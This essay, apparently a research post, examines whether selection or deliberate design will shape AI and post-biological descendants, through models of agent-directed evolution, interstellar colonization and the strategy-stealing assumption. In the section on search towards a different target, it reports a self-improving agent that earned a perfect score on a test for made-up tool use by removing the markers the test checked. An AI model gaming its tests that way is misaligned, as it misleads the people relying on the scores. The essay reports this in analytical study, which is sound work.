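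An intelligent designer could predict much better than a formula with nine inputs, and both models were at least a year old by then. Better models may well predict more. But designers who can predict a third of what will happen still depend on testing for the rest, and only the variants that pass the tests have successors.

### Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed evolution

If designers could see clearly how to improve a design, they might adapt so fast that selection hardly mattered. Lo and Zhao (2026) calculate how much faster they would adapt in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*.

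In one model, everyone in a population chooses between two actions in each generation, and only one action succeeds, the same one for everybody. Those who chose it reproduce, and the others leave no offspring. If the first action succeeds 60 per cent of the time, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when 60 per cent of its members choose it. A lineage whose members always chose the first action would die out the first time the second one succeeded.

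Lo and Zhao call the growth that a lineage loses by behaving differently its growth regret. If the first action succeeds with probability p and a fraction f of the lineage chooses it, the regret is:

R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

The regret is zero when f equals p. Suppose the first action's success rate has risen from 40 to 60 per cent. A lineage that still behaves in the old way has a regret of 0.081, so it typically grows about 8 per cent less each generation than one that has adapted.

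Lo and Zhao start with a population in which one member in 10,000 already has the new behaviour. They then compare three ways for the population to adapt:

- In Darwinian evolution, nobody changes behaviour, so the rare lineage has to outgrow the rest. Reducing the population's regret to one per cent of its starting value takes about 145 generations.
- In Lamarckian evolution, members of the old lineage learn and pass on what they have learned. If they close a tenth of the gap to the best behaviour in each generation, it takes 22 generations.
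- In agent-directed evolution, they also try out new variants of themselves before learning. Each variant closes a random share of the remaining gap, up to a half, and an evaluator picks the best. With one variant per generation it takes 6.2 generations, and with ten it takes 3.9.

In this example, Lamarckian evolution is faster in the long run only if learning closes more than 7.8 per cent of the gap in each generation. At one per cent, it takes 223 generations, longer than selection alone. Lo and Zhao also assume that every variant is an improvement. Real edits often make a program worse, so the exact figures matter less than the reason for the difference in speed, which is that most of the population can improve without being replaced.

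Selection operates in all three cases, but in the second and third its effect soon becomes small. As the old lineage learns, it comes to resemble the adapted one, and the difference in their growth disappears. Among these models' results, this one most strongly supports the idea that choice can displace selection.

But the behaviour that everyone learns is the one that makes a lineage grow fastest, so designers who bypass the slow process of selection still reach its outcome, only much sooner. This should disappoint anyone who hoped that post-biological beings would use their freedom to pursue other things.

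### Search towards a different target

Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. The agents converge on that target as quickly as they would on the right one, and trying more variants gets them there faster. They keep improving by the evaluator's measure, but their true growth regret never falls to zero.

In one case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent achieved a perfect score on a test meant to detect made-up tool use by removing the markers that the test relied on. More search would have found such tricks sooner.

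Selection can still correct the population, because it depends on which agents reproduce and not on how the evaluator rates them, but the correction may be very slow. Suppose the best behaviour is 0.60 but the evaluator's target is 0.55. The agents get close to 0.55 in about six generations. Their regret there is only 0.0051, so the lineage with the best behaviour gains about half a per cent on them each generation. If that lineage starts as one in 10,000 of the population, it would typically need about 1,800 generations to become half of it.

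A better-adapted lineage can take over only if one exists and it ignores the evaluator. If one authority set the same target for everyone, as a singleton might, no such lineage would exist.

In this model the "right" behaviour is whatever produces the most descendants, which need not be what anyone wants. Suppose the designers know that 0.60 would give them the most descendants but choose 0.55 because it makes for happier lives. They have the same disadvantage as if they had chosen 0.55 by mistake, half a per cent per generation. That is small, and a civilisation with long generations might have plenty of time to respond, but if nobody does, a lineage that made no such choice will slowly replace them.

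### Borrowed designs and planners

Both models leave out much of what intelligent designers could do. Harris acknowledges that his omits communication between AIs, strategy, coalitions and the merging of code, among other things. Lo and Zhao let agents decide how much to search, but they keep the evaluator, the agents' ability to learn and the quality of their variants fixed.

Communication between lineages would change which one wins. If A's successors could copy B's design after the first generation, A's line would grow 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48-fold in five generations and stay ahead of B's 32-fold. The better design would still spread, but across lineages as well as within them, like the cheating that Vaid's agents picked up from one another. Selection among designs would continue, while selection among lineages would weaken.

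Strategy is a more serious omission. Harris gives every program a fitness that doesn't depend on which other programs exist. Among real competitors, a design that does well against trusting rivals might do badly once they ally against it, so fitness might have no fixed maximum to converge on.

The best case for escape is that planners could understand selection and act against it. Someone who saw the table of A and B in advance and preferred A's successors would not have to accept the result. In Harris's model humans control fitness, so they could give both lines the same computing power from the second generation on, or refuse to run B at all. No earlier species could do this for its own successors, and neither model gives any reason to think such intervention would fail.

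Such a planner would be practising breeder selection. Like Bostrom's local powers, it would also have to worry about rivals, since anyone else might run B. Without coordination, planners who foresee that they will fall behind may start designing for growth themselves, which would only produce the results of selection sooner.

Planners would also have to predict which designs will have prolific descendants, which proved difficult in the experiments with self-modifying agents. They could compensate by watching lineages closely and correcting mistakes, if the lineages stayed within reach.

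### How to tell chosen change from selected change

We cannot tell from a change alone whether designers or selection caused it. Nettle ran two other simulations of singers, one in which selection favoured simple songs and learning was faithful, and one with no selection and forgetful learning. Both trends looked almost identical to the one in the simulation where selection favoured complicated songs.

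The same could happen with AI systems. Suppose that half of all designs score 40 on a test of persuasiveness and half score 60, so that the mean is 50. One generation later it is 55. At least three histories fit:

| | Successors of a design scoring 40 | Successors of a design scoring 60 | Change made by designers | Selection term | Transmission term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designers chose it | 1 | 1 | +5 | 0 | +5 |
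| Selection favoured it | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | +5 | 0 |
| Designers overcame selection | 1.5 | 0.5 | +10 | −5 | +10 |

To find out which is true, investigators would need to know which design each successor came from, how the design and its successor scored, and how many successors each design had. Self-modifying agents are good subjects because some of them record their ancestry. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes how systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine keep an archive that grows into a tree of descendants. *Network traits driving knowledge evolution in open collaboration systems* already uses the Price equation to measure selection on things that people modify on purpose. The method becomes less reliable when designers borrow from many sources, and Nettle repeats Godfrey-Smith's warning that if there are too many parents, there are no parents at all.

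The equation also describes only the generation that has just passed, and a positive selection term doesn't show that a trait caused the success associated with it. Experiments can test selection and biased learning separately. Nettle discusses studies in which each person learns something from one predecessor and passes it on to one successor, so there can be no selection. Regular grammar and familiar musical rhythms still emerged. In another study, the public chose among computer-generated tunes, which allowed selection but no biased learning, and the tunes also came to sound more like human music.

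Researchers could use populations of AI agents to separate the effects of design and selection. In one group of populations, every agent would design exactly one successor regardless of its score, so any trend would have to come from design. In a second group, agents would make random changes, and better performers would have more successors. A third group would combine design and selection. Before each test, the designers would record how many successors they expected each new agent to have. If their forecasts were nearly perfect, selection would add little to what they already knew.

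None of these populations would show whether designers can resist selection. A test would require some lineages to keep a trait they value even though it reduces their growth, while others were free to drop it. If the first group kept its share of the population for hundreds of generations without anyone limiting the second, choice would have prevailed over selection. If it kept the trait but lost its share, its members would have controlled the design of their own successors but not the makeup of the population.

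## Does competition eliminate beings that spend resources on other things?

A lineage that accepts slower growth for the sake of something it values will lose part of its share to lineages that don't, although it may keep everything it had, like the abstainers in the upload city. How far its share falls depends on how much its values slow its growth and on how long everyone keeps growing.

### How a cost compounds

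A simple growth model, meant only as an illustration, shows how much these two quantities matter. Two beings start with equal holdings. One, the expansionist, puts everything into growth. The other gives up a fraction c of its growth rate for music, friendship or whatever else it enjoys. When the expansionist's holdings have grown by a factor of X, the other's have grown by a factor of X^(1 − c), so they are X^(−c) times the expansionist's.

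Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, puts the number of star systems we can now see at more than 10²⁰. A lineage that starts with one star system and ends with all of them therefore grows by a factor X of roughly 10²⁰. If c is 1 per cent, the second being ends up 63 per cent as large as the expansionist (10^(−0.2) ≈ 0.63). The table gives its relative size for other values.

| Growth rate diverted | Expansionist grows 10¹⁰-fold | 10²⁰-fold | 10⁸⁰-fold |
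|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79% | 63% | 16% |
| 5% | 32% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 1 part in 10⁸ |
| 50% | 1 part in 10⁵ | 1 part in 10¹⁰ | 1 part in 10⁴⁰ |

If spending on other things halves the second being's growth rate, it grows ten billion times larger while the expansionist grows by a factor of 10²⁰, which leaves it about one ten-billionth as large as the expansionist. If the spending slows its growth by only 1 per cent, it never becomes negligible. The visible universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, and even after the expansionist has grown by a factor of 10⁸⁰, the second being is still about a sixth as large.

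A being keeps shrinking relative to its rival only if it keeps diverting resources from growth. If it gave away half its holdings on the first day and diverted nothing afterward, it would remain half as large as its rival, however long both grew.

Once growth stops, these proportions last only if holdings are secure. Suppose the being that spends 1 per cent of its resources on other things ends up at 63 per cent of its rival's size, but its relative size then shrinks by 1 per cent a century because it spends less on weapons. After about 41,000 years, it will be 1 per cent of its rival's size.

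The model also lets holdings grow exponentially, but the territory a lineage can reach grows at most with the cube of time. Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, points out that every new colony takes up room and has to travel past the existing ones. If colonies were strung out along a line, on average only one of each colony's offspring would be of any use, however many it had. In three dimensions, if two beings each had a universe to themselves, one with ships 1 per cent slower would hold 97 per cent as much as the other, and one with ships half as fast would hold an eighth as much. The slower being falls behind far less than it would under exponential growth, but this assumes that the two never compete for the same stars.

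### Selection at a frontier

Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* models competition to colonize the stars. Small ships called seeds land at unclaimed stars and build colonies, which then launch more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in unsettled stars, so each star goes to whoever arrives first. The colonists have varied values and act independently, and they have been spreading for so long that only those who keep up are still at the leading edge.

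If two seeds from each star survived, on average, to found new colonies, some colonists could launch a little earlier or aim for stars a little further away and still keep up their numbers. They would pull ahead and become the new leading edge. Others could do the same until there was no surplus left to trade for speed. Hanson concludes that at a stable leading edge, only one of the seeds launched from each star survives on average. A colony might therefore use up most of a star system's readily available resources to found a single successor.

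A lineage on this frontier dwindles if it spends even a small share of its resources on something like music. If it diverts 1 per cent of the resources it would have spent on seeds, it has 0.99 successors per star instead of one, and after 1,000 generations only about 4 in 100,000 of its frontier colonies are left. It could keep up its numbers by moving more slowly, but then other lineages would reach the best stars first.

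Tougher seed ships, however, are worth spending far more resources on. If one ordinary ship in a trillion survives the journey, halving the risk per light year raises that to one in a million, so a colony would spend up to a million times as many resources on each tougher ship.

Hanson expects that if colonists who fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences, they will chase the frontier instead of building lasting civilisations where they are. He compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

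Those trunks could support other beings. Resources that take too long to exploit during a race might still sustain a patient civilisation for billions of years. Hanson says perhaps the most serious omission in his analysis is slower waves of colonists with different preferences. A second wave from the same origin, travelling at 79 per cent of the speed of the first, could still reach about half the volume. Expansionists could therefore dominate the frontier without eliminating anyone in the interior, unless the first wave defended what it had left behind.

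The result also requires many generations. As *Space races* points out, settlers in Hanson's model travel short distances, so selection acts over many generations. The post *Relativistic Colonization* summarises an argument that a single solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy, where each probe would copy itself and send copies to every star. That takes only two generations, so the lineage that diverted 1 per cent to music would still have 98 per cent as many colonies as its rival, and the character of the colonised universe would depend mostly on who launched the first probes.

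In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) does not treat the wildfire as inevitable. He says the mix of plunderers and conservationists among our descendants will depend on how strongly they coordinate their behaviour during a crucial era. He notes that biologists can predict so much from competition because living things coordinate only locally.

### Racing first and spending later

Even without coordination, a being with other goals could put off pursuing them until the competition ended. In the growth model, its c is zero while growth lasts, so it ends up with as large a share as the expansionist and can then spend all of it on what it values.

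In discussions of AI, this idea is called the strategy-stealing assumption, after a post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is roughly that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage, because they can copy whatever strategy works for their rivals. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), gives the example of a utilitarian competing with a paperclip maximiser. Both gather resources in the same way and differ only in what they finally build.

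Beings don't have to do competitive work themselves to benefit from it. Carlsmith expects the labour of biological humans to become hopelessly uncompetitive, but he separates labour from the values that direct it. A parent who hires a security guard, for example, uses a professional's labour to protect children the parent cares about. Similarly, an upload could spend its days playing music while machines it owned competed as hard as anyone's.

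A probe would have to carry its owner's values, but these might add very little to its load, because it needs engines, shielding, an artificial intelligence, star maps and a technical library anyway. The values could be stored in the library as instructions about what to do after the race, or the probe could carry only an order to obey messages that arrive later.

Suppose two civilisations ten light years apart start expanding at the same moment, each star goes to whoever reaches it first, and ships can fly freely through each other's territory. If one side's ships are slower by a small fraction p, that side gets a ball of space with a radius of about 10/(2p) light years, and its rival gets everything outside. If its ships are 1 per cent slower, the ball is about 1,000 light years across. If the reachable universe extends ten billion light years, the difference in speed has to be well below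 one part in two billion for the slower side to get close to half. A difference of one part in a trillion would easily be small enough, and random delays would matter more than the difference in speed.

Cosmic expansion is carrying distant galaxies away from us, and those beyond a certain distance are already permanently out of reach. Without this limit, the faster side would eventually take nearly everything, however small its advantage.

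If pure expansionists burn whole stars to make their next ships slightly faster, a patient rival has to do the same for a while, so it can't save all its resources. It can stop as the remaining territory runs out, because fewer colonies are left to win. A civilisation that burned everything within half of its final radius and nothing further out would lose the resources in only an eighth of its final volume.

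### Values that cost something throughout

Some values, however, restrict how a being competes. Carlsmith's examples include refusing to lie or steal, and having frail biological humans to protect. If the fastest way to grow involves running miserable workers or setting up a tyranny, a being that objects to these things can't copy the strategy and make up for it afterwards. In the growth model, such commitments reduce the growth rate for as long as they are kept. A ban on cruelty that took a tenth off a lineage's growth rate would leave it 1 per cent as large as an unscrupulous rival once the rival had grown by a factor of 10²⁰.

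Caution can also be a competitive disadvantage. Carlsmith worries that less reflective agents might gain an advantage even while making mistakes by their own standards. While a civilisation spends a thousand years deciding what it values, others may launch their probes. According to the comment *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, beings can also fall behind because they need humans to survive continuously and work out what to spend the resources on, which a paperclip maximiser does not. The comment adds that simple goals are easier to coordinate around, and that institutions are easier to build when their goals are easy to check.

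Caring about the rest of the world can also weaken a being's bargaining position. *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists* gives an example with two players, A and B. A values its own victory at 3 and B's at 2, while B values its own victory at 3 and A's at 0. Both value mutual destruction at 0. A moves first and can surrender, pass the turn to B, or press a button that gives A a 60 per cent chance of victory and a 40 per cent chance of mutual destruction. If A passes, B has the same options, and if both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

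If A passes, B would press the button, because 0.6 × 3 is more than 0.5 × 3, so passing is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A. Pressing the button is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to A, and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders. A had the same moves as B and moved first, but lost because it cared more about avoiding destruction.

Carlsmith thinks the hardest rivals would be beings he calls locusts, which value growth and consumption for their own sake. A utilitarian and a paperclip maximiser would both regret burning a galaxy to gain a little speed, so they have a reason to agree not to. Locusts would not regret it and would gain nothing from a truce. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that coordination could prevent many races that harm everyone involved, but he thinks the best futures would probably require somebody to stop beings with locust-like values from gaining power, despite the danger of giving anyone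 that much control.

He admits that his argument is a little unfair, because he can choose whichever rival would do best against good values. Real competition might never produce a true locust. But agents that begin to value power for its own sake may gain an advantage, so selection could push a population toward valuing it that way even if no agent did at first.

The same pressure threatens patient lineages from within. Suppose that in each generation one in 1,000 of a patient civilisation's colonies comes to value expansion for its own sake and never changes back. After two generations, 99.8 per cent of the colonies would still want what the founders wanted, but after 1,000 generations only 37 per cent would, even if the converts grew no faster than the rest. Direct launches to distant galaxies involve fewer generations, so they would help to preserve values as well as limit selection between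 lineages.

A colony copied exactly could still change as it learned. Bostrom suggests "safety pacts", in which an upload that plans to change itself first appoints a trusted overseer, perhaps a copy of itself, with authority to reverse any changes the upload's earlier self would have rejected. The overseer would have to stay unchanged throughout the race, and a colony light years from home would need its own overseer.

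Even if locusts won completely, some of what other beings value might survive. Locusts would have to be intelligent to build spaceships and solve new problems, and Carlsmith thinks it is an open question whether consciousness comes with that sort of intelligence. He is more doubtful about pleasure and beauty, and expects that locusts would still fight wars.

### Selection for cooperation

Vallstrom's paper gives a more hopeful reason to expect some of these values to survive: selection often favours cooperation. Its example has two pairs of equally capable foragers. One day, one forager in each pair finds food and the other finds nothing. In the first pair, the lucky forager shares and both live. In the second, the lucky one keeps everything and its neighbour starves. When the luck is later reversed, the forager who shared receives food in return, while the hoarder has no neighbour left to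 help it.

The lucky forager lost little by sharing because it had more food than it could put to good use. Vallstrom predicts that cooperation will increase as societies grow richer, since each additional unit of resources brings less benefit than the last. If benefit rises with the logarithm of wealth, a being with 100 units loses about 0.01 in benefit by giving one away, while a being with only one unit gains 0.69 by receiving it. A rich being therefore loses little by helping and may gain a valuable partner.

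Vallstrom also simulated a population that repeatedly played games about dividing a pie. After a first game, the program matched the more cooperative proposers with the more cooperative responders for a second. Offers in the second game settled at around half the pie, and rose above half if good responders also increased what the proposers gained. Because the program did the matching, the simulation supports the claim that cooperation spreads when cooperators can find each other, but not the claim that they could do so across interstellar distances.

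The evidence from humans in Vallstrom's own survey is mixed. Wealthy people returned misdelivered money more often than poor people did. But people tended to offer a smaller share when experimenters gave them a larger sum to divide, and in some experiments they became less reluctant to lie as the reward for lying grew.

A bigger difficulty for Vallstrom's argument is that selection depends on how many descendants a being leaves, not on its well-being. An upload's enjoyment of life might level off as it gets richer, but twice the money still buys twice as many copies. An expansionist's returns don't diminish in the way the argument requires until the good sites are taken and there is nowhere left to run extra copies. The argument therefore applies better to a full universe than to one that is still filling up.

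Cooperation also favours partners who have something to offer, so it would not protect beings with nothing to trade. Beings that spend much of their time on art or philosophy might do well if others wanted to buy what they made, or if they had useful knowledge. Expansionists who cooperated with each other might become better at taking what they wanted from everyone else.

### The facts that would decide

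The growth model gives a rough estimate of the defensive advantage a lineage would need to keep its holdings. Suppose a defender can hold a star against an attacker that spends up to D times as much, and both sides devote the same fraction of their resources to fighting. If the expansionist grows by a factor of X, a lineage that diverts a fraction c of its growth rate ends up smaller by a factor of X^c, and it is safe from that rival if D is at least X^c. After growth by a factor of 10²⁰, a tenfold advantage for defenders protects a lineage that diverts up to 5 per cent, and a thousandfold advantage protects one that diverts up to 15 per cent.

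Nobody knows how large D would be. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk gave about an 80 per cent chance that defence has the advantage in space, because colonies would be far apart and hard to reach quickly, so whoever arrived first could easily prepare. The commenter also suggested that the most efficient large structures might be easy targets because they could not dodge. Carlsmith was surprised by how confident people are about this subject.

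An attacker might also want to destroy territory instead of capturing it. The commenter thought there might be a 40 per cent chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. Defending individual stars would not stop this, so somebody would have to police every being capable of causing it.

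The length of the growth phase depends partly on physics and partly on choice. Cosmic expansion limits how much anyone can reach, and the design of the probes determines whether filling that space takes two generations or millions. Growth could also restart after it seemed to have ended, if a new technology made more resources usable. A lineage that had turned its resources to other things too early would then compete from a weaker position.

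How much values slow growth may be the easiest of these facts to investigate, because it doesn't require interstellar travel. Researchers could give AI agents the same abilities and starting funds in a simulated economy, forbid some of them to deceive or exploit others, and measure how much more slowly those agents grew. By the formula above, a 1 per cent slowdown would require a defensive advantage of 1.6 to one, while a 10 per cent slowdown would require 100 to one.
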